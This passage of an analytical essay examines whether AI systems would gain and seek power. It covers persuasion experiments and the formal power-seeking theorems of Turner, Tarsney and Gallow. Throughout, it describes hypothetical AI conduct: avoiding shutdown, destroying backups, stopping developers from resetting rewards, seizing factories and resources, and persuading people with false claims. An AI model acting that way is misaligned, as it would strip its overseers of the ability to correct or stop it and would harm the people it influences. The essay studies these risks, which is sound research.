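Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give some evidence of how far the use of AI can lag behind its ability. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The slides put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Narayanan also cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan says this does not seem to be because anyone has found a task that radiologists do better than AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

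The usage figures are old for this field, and current models are much more capable. The figures also measure how quickly customers adopt a technology that someone else made. A system that used its own inventions would not have to wait for millions of people to learn new habits. It would still need materials and somewhere to work, and if it operated openly it would have to obey the law.

The AI Futures Project replies that self-improvement will produce models so capable that all such calculations about what AI cannot do will be irrelevant. This reply is more convincing for technical limits than for limits such as a court's refusal to transfer land or a regulator's refusal to license a reactor. To overcome such a refusal, a system would have to change people's minds, deceive them or use force, and greater scientific ability does not obviously help with the first two. *AI is not normal technology*,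 another critical reply, accepts that adoption is slow where safety is critical, but predicts that AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

### Whether copies could win cooperation

If power comes from getting many people to collaborate, a system that can be run as many copies has an advantage, because it does not have to recruit its first thousand collaborators. A reader replying to Patel's essay argues that human groups need both technical and social ability, which are seldom found in one person. A brilliant physicist may understand nothing about how society works, and a powerful president may have little idea what the people he commands could do with physics and technology. The reader thinks that an AI system could have both kinds of understanding, and that thousands of nearly identical copies could use them to pursue the same goals.

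Copies of an AI system might cooperate unusually well, since they would start with the same knowledge and skills. But they would not automatically share a purpose, as two copies working for opposing law firms would have contrary instructions. Agreement among copies also would not give them authority over anyone else, because soldiers, judges and landowners would still have to go along with them. So it matters a lot whether AI systems can persuade people.

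The best evidence on this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, usually for about 15 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI model about a nonpolitical topic.

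The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue for, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points further. The models' advantage over professional canvassers, many of whom had held thousands of such conversations, was 5.9 points.

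Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap. They gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them argue with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. The debaters improved by one point, which could easily have been chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37.

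The models seem to have won by supplying more information faster, not through special insight into their listeners. The information did not have to be true. Across the experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

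These effects had faded when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI models' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither kind of persuader still had a detectable effect when participants in the donation experiment had a new £1 to give away.

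Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiments make that prediction seem less likely to be right, but they do not refute it. Giving a few pence to a well-known charity does not really go against a person's interests. The prediction was also about teams of people with simple automated tools, whereas each persuader in the experiments worked alone and could not paste in prepared text.

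Changing someone's survey answer is also very different from having authority over them. Soldiers follow a general's orders even when they disagree, and that authority lasts. The study's participants were paid volunteers who didn't know their persuaders. However, a developer with enough hardware can run a million conversations at once, far more than a human debater can hold. Hackenburg and colleagues think that for mass persuasion the number of people reached can matter more than how persuasive each conversation is, and they leave open whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

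Persuasive skill does not come from scientific ability, even if the same models have both. A system that took control by persuading people would be powerful, but its batteries and catalysts might have contributed little to that power. The experiments therefore make it more plausible that a capable AI system could gain power, but they are little evidence that its power would come from technology.

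### Whose power it is

Suppose a company's AI system invents a better battery. The company patents it, and a customer uses the same system to design a cheaper electric car. Both gain power, but the system may not. It has power of its own only to the extent that it can affect events without their agreement. If the company can switch it off and the customer can reject its designs, most of the power its inventions create belongs to the company and the customer.

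Owners and users may also want different things. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Wealthy campaigns, companies and governments might get the best systems first. Or, if everyone has equal access, influence could pass to the developers, who decide which positions their models will argue for. The researchers add that cheap persuasion could instead help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. The same questions apply to a system that designs drugs or weapons, since a developer that decides which requests to refuse has some control over what every user can build.

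Nielsen thinks people worry too much about who is in control. He says the fundamental issue is the power the machines confer, whether people or the machines themselves use it. Deep understanding of nature can be used for good or ill. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. He doubts that anyone could have had the benefits without the dangers. He gives the example of a doomsday cult member who asks a superintelligent system to design a virus and help release it.

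Nielsen argues that training systems to refuse dangerous requests will not prevent misuse everywhere, because armed forces and some open-source developers will want systems without such limits. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that for a few hundred dollars he could retrain a freely available model to be much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. A system that always does what its user wants also gives no protection against a user who, like the cultist, intends harm.

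How bad this would be depends on whether some cheap and simple technology could end humanity, as Bostrom's Vulnerable World hypothesis holds. Nobody knows of such a technology. Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that institutions will manage, for example by controlling the equipment that makes genetic material and by using AI for defence. He expects this to work in the short term but doubts that institutions can keep up over a longer period, because a superintelligent system might find in a few years what would otherwise have taken centuries.

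Nielsen's own historical example shows that a group can have a weapon and still fail to use it effectively. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits in the mid-1990s, included people with scientific expertise. According to a historian Nielsen quotes, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin in its possession to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Nielsen fears that a superintelligent adviser would supply the competence such groups have lacked.

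An attack of this kind needs no authority, so Patel's objection does not apply. But the power to destroy serves far fewer goals than control over resources and people. A cult with a deadly virus could not use it to cure a disease or run a factory. It could threaten to release the virus unless others did as it asked, and nuclear-armed states gain influence from threats of this sort. But those states also have territory and armies, which make it dangerous to test their threats.

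## Why power is useful for most goals

Control over resources and people is useful to a system only if it helps the system achieve its goal. Premise 3 is that it nearly always does. There are infinitely many possible goals, so nobody can check this one goal at a time. Researchers instead imagine picking a goal at random and ask how often an agent with that goal would do better with more power. The random pick represents our ignorance of the agent's goal, not how developers choose goals for real systems, and several of the objections depend on that difference.

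### A choice between one outcome and two

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. Door X leads to outcome A, and door Y lets the agent choose between outcomes B and C. We know nothing about the agent's goal, so we treat each outcome as equally likely to be its favourite. The agent takes door X only if A is its favourite, which happens one time in three, so two thirds of goals favour Y. Y has this advantage only because it offers more outcomes. If it offered n outcomes, the share of goals favouring it would be n/(n + 1), which is 90% when n is nine.

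If door Y is risky, an agent that goes through it has probability p of getting the worst possible outcome instead of a choice. The new share depends on how strongly agents prefer one outcome to another, so we give each outcome a utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the agent values it. The worst outcome has utility 0. The simplest assumption is that the utilities of A, B and C are independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1.

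Let M be the larger of the utilities of B and C. Door Y is worth (1 − p)M on average, and the agent takes it if that is more than the utility of A. Since A's utility is spread evenly, the chance that it falls below any given number between 0 and 1 is that number itself. The share of agents that take door Y is therefore the average value of (1 − p)M. The larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so

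share that takes Y = (1 − p) × 2/3

When p is 25%, the share is one half. If the risk is any higher, most goals favour the safe door.

As the number of outcomes behind door Y grows, the share of agents that choose it approaches 1 − p, so a risk above 50% would put most agents off no matter how many outcomes the door offered. The risk agents will accept also depends on how good the safe outcome, A, is. If A, B and C all have utilities between 0.9 and 1 and only the disaster has utility 0, a 10% risk is enough to keep practically every agent away from door Y, because Y is worth at most 0.9 and A is worth at least that much.

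In all these versions the agent must give up A to get a choice of B and C. If door Y offered all three outcomes without risk, it would be at least as good as door X for every goal and better for two thirds of them. The capacity claim is mostly about cases like this, because a system that invents a new technology can usually still use its old ones.

### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Real agents can seldom guarantee an outcome, so Tarsney's formal definition of power uses lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. Each strategy open to an agent in its present situation produces a lottery. Under this definition, one situation gives an agent more power than another if it makes a larger set of lotteries available. The agent then picks the lottery with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

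Tarsney assumes very little about the random goal. It must not favour any outcome in advance, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes always gives an equally likely goal. It must not rule out any pattern of utilities. The agent must also care about something, because an agent that valued every outcome equally would have no reason to do anything. He does not assume that utilities are independent or evenly spread, so his results cover many more cases than the calculation with the doors.

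Tarsney tests four definitions of "larger". For each, he asks how likely a random agent is to choose the more powerful of two situations. Convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful situation as the other, strict if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolute if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

| Definition | What the more powerful situation offers | Convergence |
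|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other offers, with room to adjust each one in any direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, once we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, once we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

Inclusion applies to the door that offers all three outcomes. No agent loses by taking it and some gain, but convergence is not absolute, because an agent whose favourite is A gains nothing. Interiority applies to resources such as money, energy or computing power, if they make the agent better at everything. With these resources, an agent can take whatever lottery it would have chosen before and move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others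 therefore benefits, and would accept at least a small risk to get the resources.

Tarsney concedes that real options rarely fit these two definitions, because most choices close off something. The definitions that allow relabelling are meant to cover more cases. In the original example, door Y does not offer A, but if we swap the labels A and B, everything behind door X is also behind door Y.

When outcomes can be relabelled, an option can count as more powerful than another without more agents choosing it. Suppose one option gives a 1/2 chance of A, a 1/3 chance of B and a 1/6 chance of C. A rival option lets the agent choose between two lotteries. The first gives A a 1/3 chance and B a 1/2 chance, the second gives A a 1/6 chance and B a 2/3 chance, and both give C a 1/6 chance. The rival is more powerful by permuted inclusion, since swapping A and B turns the single lottery into the first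 of these two. But both of the rival's lotteries just move probability from A to B, so agents that prefer A will avoid the rival and agents that prefer B will take it. A random agent is equally likely to be of either kind, and the second lottery doesn't attract any agents that the first would not.

Tarsney uses the definitions to support some older claims about what is useful to agents. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one over what happens in its absence. If it could have produced the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power as destruction. Free information also leaves an agent with at least as much power as before, because the agent can always act as if it had not learned anything. Tarsney is more cautious about resources, since the claim that anything helps with every possible end requires a good deal of idealization.

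### Why no measure ranks every pair of situations

Tarsney proves that, unless we know more about where agents' goals come from, no single number for power exists such that random agents always tend to choose the situation with the higher number.

His proof works for any number of outcomes above two. With ten outcomes, for example, a power of veto might let an agent rule out one and leave the other nine equally likely, while a power of promotion might let it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The promoted outcome would have a probability of 3/12, or 25%, and the others would have 1/12 each.

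An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one does better with the veto, which rules that outcome out, while promotion leaves about an 8% chance of it. An agent that wants one outcome and regards all the others as worthless does better with promotion, which gives it a 25% chance of success, compared with 11% for the veto. Which power is greater therefore depends on whether agents are easy or hard to please, and we can't determine that by treating all the outcomes alike.

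This limits the behaviour claim, because in many choices we can't predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. It weakens the capacity claim much less. If the agent had no influence, each of the ten outcomes would have a 10% chance, including the one outcome that the first agent dreads and the one that the second agent desires. Both agents do better with either power than with neither. We can therefore say that influence is useful even when we can't say which of two kinds is more useful.

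The ranking problem also shrinks as power grows. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent that maximizes expected utility could be better off without it. Nobody will have absolute power, but Tarsney points out that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so an agent with very little influence might take large risks to get it. He thinks his results predict less about a world like the present one. In that world, even the most powerful people cannot hope for anything close to absolute power, and pursuing power is risky and rules out a quiet private life.

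Premise 3 is therefore most secure for a system that could control almost everything, but it is hardest to show that scientific ability would give a system that much control. For a system with a few good patents and a rented laboratory, how useful more power would be depends on the system's goal and what it would take to get that power.

### Turner's theorem about keeping options open

The best-known theorem on this subject is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). The paper studies reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. The agent acts in a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. At each step it takes an action, moves to a new state and receives that state's reward. A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards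 count for less, and a patient agent has a γ close to 1.

Let V*(s, γ) be the total discounted reward that an agent can collect from state s if it follows the best policy for its goal, and let R(s) be the reward for being in s. The power of state s is

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is the average over all the goals that the agent might have. The formula leaves out R(s) because an agent already in s can no longer influence that reward. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power is thus roughly the reward per step that an agent could expect if it pursued a random goal as well as possible.

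Suppose s leads to n final states, and the agent must pick one and stay there for good. If each has an independent reward spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula gives s a power of n/(n + 1). Its power is 1/2 with one final state, 2/3 with two, and 3/4 with three. The arithmetic is the same as for the doors, but here the result is the average reward rather than the share of goals.

Thorstad sets out the two main results. The first applies when an agent in state A can do everything, after relabelling, that it could do in state B. Of all the ways to reassign the rewards among states, at least as many then give A more power than B as give it less. The second result also requires that the agent cannot reach either state's region by some third route. Moving towards the region with more options is then optimal for at least as many reassignments as moving towards the other.

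Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown. A model usually represents shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, so shutting down leads to only one outcome, like door X, while staying on leaves many possible. Staying on is therefore better under most reassignments of the rewards.

The theorem covers only optimal agents in worlds they can observe completely. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) accept that agents can't observe the real world completely and that trained agents may not be close to optimal. They extend the result to "retargetable" decision-makers, roughly systems that someone could redirect towards different outcomes by changing what they aim at. They also show that when one choice opens many more options than another, it is better for many more goals. If going right opens 500 times as many options as going left, then right is better for at least 500 times as many reassigned goals.

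Even in these models, agents do not always take the route with more power. For example, a crossroads might lead to three towns, while a quicker side road leads to only two of them. If each town is equally likely to be the destination, only a third of travellers should go through the crossroads, although it offers more choice. The rest lose nothing by having the crossroads available, but the side road gets them to their town sooner. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the action that gains more power is optimal for only a third of goals.

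### Resources and the regions of a model universe

An older model, from *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), represents resources directly. It divides a universe into regions and lets an agent move resources between them. The agent values each region's final state separately and tries to maximize the total. The paper calls a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and produces some more. Building solar panels is an example, since they generate more energy than it takes to make them.

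Suppose the agent does not care what happens in some region, but resources from there would let it do better elsewhere. If it can extract those resources while using up fewer than it gains, every optimal plan takes something from the region. Even an agent that does care about the region will take resources from it if the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose there. The model also allows the agent to trade with whoever lives in the region, but the agent does so only as long as trading gets it more than taking what it wants.

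Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their mathematics is not difficult. Resources can never hurt the agent in their model because it can leave them unused without penalty. They acknowledge that no real system could find the best plan every time. The model is also hard to use for studying self-preservation, because the agent is outside the universe it acts on.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) is unimpressed by the case of the indifferent agent. He writes that a machine indifferent to people would unsurprisingly treat them badly, just as he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. He adds that designers set how much the agent values each region, and that if they gave a high value to the region where people live, the agent would bring resources there from everywhere else.

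This is a good objection to the conclusion that such an agent would be dangerous. But Thorstad's benevolent agent also benefits from acquiring resources that are easy to get. It collects them for the same reason as the indifferent agent and uses them to help people, as we would expect from premise 3.

### Whether the result is trivial

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful for most goals true but uninteresting. If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively at no cost, then it is useful, but only in the way that free birthday candles or a free ability to dance the Macarena would be. He says we should not conclude from this that superintelligent machines will carry candles or dance.

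Tarsney replies that his definition of power does not mention the agent's ends, so he has to prove that power is useful. His results also imply that agents would sometimes make sacrifices or take risks to get power, which would not follow from a tautology. The traveller who avoids the crossroads supports him on a related point, by showing that seeking power is not optimal by definition.

Gallow is right that the result for inclusion is simple, but it assumes that an agent can ignore its new options without any disadvantage, which can be false. Gallow gives two ways for this to fail. A longer menu takes longer to read, and people with shorter menus may resent whoever has the longer one. The reading might not bother an AI system that thinks fast, but resentment is a more serious problem. If a new ability alarmed the system's developers so much that they shut it down, the system would have been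 better off without that ability.

An agent may also have reason to fear its own later choices. Tarsney assumes that agents are certain their goals will not change. Someone on a diet does not assume this, and may sensibly keep the refrigerator empty even though a full one offers more options.

An earlier draft of Gallow's paper describes a stranger case, in which an agent that wants only paperclips gives some up to avoid information. People who have studied its program, and whose predictions are never wrong, have predicted whether it will hand over one paperclip at the end of a game. If they predicted that it would, they have already given it 100. An agent that knows the prediction will keep its paperclip, since handing it over can't change what it was given. The predictors foresaw this, so they gave it nothing. Suppose the agent follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act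 you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen. If it doesn't know the prediction, it hands over the paperclip and turns out to have received the 100. It should therefore be willing to give up as many as 90 paperclips to stay ignorant, since it would still gain 9.

Gallow uses the case to compare theories of rational choice over time, but the case is also an exception to the rule that free information never hurts. It requires someone who can predict the agent perfectly, which is far-fetched for people but less so for software, because a developer can copy and test it. Such exceptions are a good reason to say "nearly any goal in most situations" instead of "any goal in any situation", but they are no reason to think that more power would usually be useless or harmful.

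### The limited biases that Gallow finds

Gallow's main argument is about what agents would choose. He finds it plausible that at least some items on the usual list, which includes power, technology and resources, would be valuable to have. But he says he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he would rather keep the time it would take.

To test the claim about pursuit, he imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. In a single decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. With three or more acts, it can be somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. An act with one certain result might be very good or very bad for a random goal, while the value of an act with many possible results is an average over them. That average usually falls somewhere in the middle, so the act is seldom the best. The bias can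 be modest. In one illustration in the draft, the probabilities of the three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

When an agent makes several decisions in a row, Gallow finds two more biases. The agent tends to preserve its desires, and it tends to make choices that leave it more choices later. Suppose that each day it can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. An agent with randomly chosen desires will probably wait on the first day, because it would have to prefer that day's prize to all the later ones to take it. It is more controversial whether an agent should keep its present desires in order to promote them. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require this, because an agent that drops a goal is not failing to pursue any goal it still has.

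Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, new technology or more resources. He uses Russian roulette to show how a bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk its life. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death and face the same choice again if it survives. If the game allows at most nine rounds, the agent has ten possible plans, and only one takes the safe option immediately. An agent equally likely to adopt any of these plans therefore plays at least one round 90% of the time.

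The example works because the safe option leads to no further choices. Outside the game, an agent that stays alive normally has many choices ahead of it, so the same bias would favour caution. Gallow is still right that everything depends on the details of the decision.

A stronger objection, from a commenter on the draft, is that any two complete plans may be equally likely to beat each other even if nearly all of the best plans begin in the same way. In a simple version of the commenter's model, an agent has 1,000 steps to move a number from zero to a target. Each step changes the number by 0.01, but the agent can use one step to improve its technology, after which each step changes the number by 0.1. Without the improvement, the agent can move the number no further than 10 in either direction. If the targets are spread evenly between −50 and 50, four in five agents cannot reach theirs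 without it.

Gallow answered that two of his biases have opposite effects here. More plans begin with a step that gains power, but those plans are also less predictable, and he had no idea which effect would be larger. The commenter replied that one could make the world fully predictable and keep the number of available actions the same, so that neither bias applied. The simple version meets both conditions, and most agents in it still choose the technology. But if the targets all lay within 0.05 of zero, no agent would need the improvement. Technology is worth pursuing for goals that are hard to reach from where the agent starts, and how many of those a random draw contains depends on how we describe the possible outcomes.

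### From usefulness to pursuit

Thorstad separates three claims: Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The capacity claim requires only Goal Realization, which is that power would help with a wide range of goals. The behaviour claim requires Goal Pursuit, which is that agents are likely to seek power. The prediction that AI systems will take permanent control from humanity also requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

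Thorstad objects to the last two. He notes that Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjecture that agents would gather resources in ways that harm everyone else. An agent could also satisfy the theorem by putting itself in a good position to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

One of his objections is a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent only counts sheep in different ways. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland has 100 states and the world outside has two, counting states suggests that about 98% of goals favour Dreamland. If most agents would therefore enter it, the danger is easy to fix. If a sensible agent would instead see that the states in Dreamland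 are much alike, we should not have counted them separately, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown loses its support.

This is a serious problem for any argument that only counts options. An agent in Dreamland can choose among 100 states, but it can't affect anything that most recognizable goals are about. The capacity claim avoids this problem because Tarsney's inclusion does not depend on how many states we count, and it does not rank Dreamland above the world. An agent that gains the ability to count sheep while keeping all its old abilities is no worse off, but one that gives up the world to count sheep may lose nearly everything.

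Thorstad also questions why it should matter what an agent would do if its values were shuffled. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of shuffled versions of him that would commit a crime, but hardly changes the chance that he would commit one. Similarly, he argues that if an AI system has learned decent values from reasonably good training, it doesn't have them just by luck.

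This is reassuring only to the extent that training reliably instils decent values, which the theorems do not cover. Like his scruples about robbing a bank, the point is relevant only to the claim about behaviour.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the separate worry that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. In the formal models, a means promotes a goal if it raises the agent's expected utility, but it is harder to say whether real systems have anything like a utility function.

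Agents could also dislike power for its own sake. Tarsney agrees that a strong enough aversion would keep an agent from seeking power however useful it was, so convergence could no longer be absolute. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we should think it just as likely to like power as to dislike it, so agents might still tend to seek power on balance. But developers who can train an aversion to power into a system and check that it is there would know something about that system's preferences.

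Even an agent that seeks power need not take any from other people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each meek enough to accept any toppings another suggests. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and none has it at the others' expense. Their power conflicts only if they want different toppings and stop giving way. An AI system and the people around it could be in either position. If both want the same land or electricity, the system can gain control of it only by reducing people's control.

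## Goals that weaken a capable system

According to Premise 4, few goals undermine the power of the system that has them. A goal could do this by making the system less capable, or by leading people or rival machines to take its power away. Goals that only leave the power unused don't count against the premise, because the system can start using it when its instructions or circumstances change.

### Goals against ability or survival

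The clearest exceptions are goals about the system's own intelligence. Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis and says that the original is false if taken literally. A machine that wanted to be much less efficient could start at any level of intelligence, but it would not stay there for long. The same is true of a machine that wanted to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. Armstrong also sets aside goals that are too complicated to use. A machine that needed twenty years each time it checked its goal could not act intelligently, however well it reasoned.

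An agent with an ordinary goal may also have reason to give up some of its ability. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. Similarly, an agent with reliable expert advisers might find that its own knowledge isn't worth the space it takes up. This is a much weaker exception, because the agent drops only what it no longer needs and can still achieve its goal as long as the advisers stay.

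Omohundro lists three odd cases in which an agent would change its own goals. Only the first would clearly harm the agent's ability to pursue a goal. In that case, the agent's goal is for the record of its goals to read zero, so it overwrites the record. Omohundro calls this obscure and probably not something anyone would want to design. In the second case, a goal takes up so much storage that the agent deletes the parts it never expects to use, which saves memory. In the third, the agent gives itself a desire for revenge, even at its own expense, and lets its rivals see it so that they believe its threats. This may protect the agent from attack.

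An AI system whose goal is to be shut down loses all its ability once it succeeds, but power could still be useful to it beforehand. If its developers would restart it, a system whose goal is to stay off permanently would be more likely to succeed if it could first destroy its backups or stop the developers from using them. A system whose goal is a single shutdown would not have this reason to seek power.

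### Goals about the system's own reward

Omohundro's chess robot might store a count of its wins in memory. If its goal is to maximise that count, it can stop playing and increase the number directly. Researchers call this "wireheading", after experiments in which rats with wires in their brains' pleasure centres pressed a button to stimulate themselves and refused food. A scientific system that did the same would no longer need its laboratory. It would keep its knowledge at first, but it might lose some of its ability through neglect, as the rats did, or its owners might switch it off because it had stopped working.

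However, a reward stored as a number in a computer's memory lasts only as long as the computer does. Arbital considers a superintelligent machine that wants only to keep one button pressed for as long as possible. It would build fortresses around the button, and store energy to maintain them and repair the button. Similarly, a machine that wanted its reward to stay high for a thousand years would gain from being able to stop its developers, who could reset the number at any time.

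Whether a system with this kind of goal leaves power unused therefore depends on how far ahead it looks. If it cares only about its reward at this moment, it gains nothing by guarding the computer against next year's dangers. Omohundro thinks designers can avoid the problem by defining the goal as what they want to happen in the world, such as games actually won. But the system would then have a reason to use power, and people would lose any protection they got from its leaving that power unused.

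### Short-term goals

Many goals concern only the near future. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace points out that someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game should not spend that time gathering resources to improve their chess. She argues that utility maximizers have reason to change the world drastically only if they care enough about the distant future.

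A simple model shows how much they would have to care. Suppose a system produces one unit of something it values each year, and it values each year's output at a fraction δ of the output of the year before. This fraction is the yearly discount factor. If the system carries on in the same way for ever, its total is

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ)

It could instead produce nothing for T years while it develops a technology that multiplies its output by k in every later year. Its total would then be

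kδ^T/(1 − δ)

The investment pays if this is more than 1/(1 − δ), so kδ^T must be greater than 1. In other words,

δ > k^(−1/T)

If the technology takes five years and makes the system ten times as productive, the threshold is 10^(−1/5), or about 0.63. A system that values next year's output at half of this year's would turn the technology down, even though the gain would be permanent.

Some goals have a deadline instead. Suppose output counts equally in every year up to year H and not at all afterward. The system produces H units if it doesn't invest and k(H − T) if it does, so investing is better when H is greater than kT/(k − 1), which is about 5.6 years in the same example. Ordinary business plans can extend that far, so a goal doesn't have to span centuries for technology to be worth developing.

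Scientific ability also reduces T. If the system could develop the same technology in a month, the threshold for δ would fall to 10^(−12), and the work would be worthwhile even with a deadline 34 days away. A short-term goal therefore restrains a system less if it invents things quickly, although some projects would still take too long because they require years of experiments.

Bostrom accepts that a system which heavily discounts the future may not invest in new technology. But he shows that discounting need not stop an expansion already under way. Suppose a system can send out probes that gather resources and build more probes. Resources that a probe gathers 100 million years from now are worth almost nothing to the system today, but so are the resources it will use on the probe then. If the probe is worth those resources at the time, it is still worth them after discounting, because discounting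 shrinks the value of what the probe uses and what it gathers by roughly the same factor.

Grace thinks developers may have little economic reason to train AI with very long-term goals, since people often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead. If she is right, many systems will not develop all the power they could, but they could still use the abilities they already have.

### Goals that a system can satisfy

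A paperclip maker that wants as many paperclips as possible always has more to do. One that wants exactly 32 can finish, and then it has little to gain from taking risks. Suppose its present plan has a 99% chance of success. A bolder plan, such as seizing a factory, would raise this to 99.9% if it worked, but has a probability p of ending in total failure. Since the system cares only about success, it should choose the bolder plan only if

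(1 − p) × 0.999 > 0.99

so p must be less than 1 − 0.99/0.999, or about 0.9%. Compare a system whose present plan has only a 10% chance of success, and which could raise this to 90%. It should accept the bolder plan at any risk of total failure below about 89%.

A system that has nearly achieved its goal therefore has a strong reason to avoid dangerous gambles, but only a weak reason to refuse power it can get safely. Bostrom notes that a system with 32 finished paperclips could use extra resources to check that there really were 32 and that each met the specification. It could then check again, and although each check would add less certainty than the one before, the system would have no reason to stop if checking sacrificed nothing it cares about.

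The system would stop checking its paperclips if its goal included a small penalty for using electricity. For example, if another check raised the chance of success by 0.0001 but the electricity counted as a loss of 0.001, the system would not make the check. Real businesses count electricity costs, so a commercial paperclip machine would probably not behave like Bostrom's, provided those costs were part of the machine's goal and not just recorded by its owner.

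Greater ability weakens the protection here too, because bold plans might be safe for a very capable system. If seizing the factory carried only a 0.1% risk of total failure, that plan would give the system a 99.8% chance of success, which is better than 99%.

### Conflicting motives

Most of these examples give the system one goal, but a real system might have many. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that staying in operation might help a system with one of its goals but conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. He adds that an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, would greatly set back many goals. For example, a system that cares about human welfare as well as paperclips has a reason not to cause one.

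Arbital gives the example of someone who treasures a particular oak tree and will not cut it down for wood. That person may still have an axe, so such a motive restrains the use of power without reducing it.

An AI system's goals can reduce its ability if they are badly inconsistent. Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, wasting time and energy. He expects a self-improving system to find and remove such faults. Grace is less sure that the repairs would work. She imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. If it tries to fix this by deciding that oranges are only as good as pears, its preferences are still circular.

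A system could have circular preferences about fruit and still be an excellent chemist. Its work would suffer only if the inconsistency affected how it did research, for instance by making it abandon every project halfway through for another.

### Limits that developers build in

Developers may deliberately restrain a system instead of hoping that its goals will do so. The best-known aim is corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the idea in 2015 with four requirements, which Thorstad lists. A corrigible system tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, and it preserves the programmers' control as it changes.

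Another idea is mild optimisation, which limits how hard a system tries. A mild optimiser might stop once it finds a good enough battery design, instead of searching for the best possible one. Developers could also train a system to stop thinking whenever it approaches a dangerous topic, such as how to deceive its operators.

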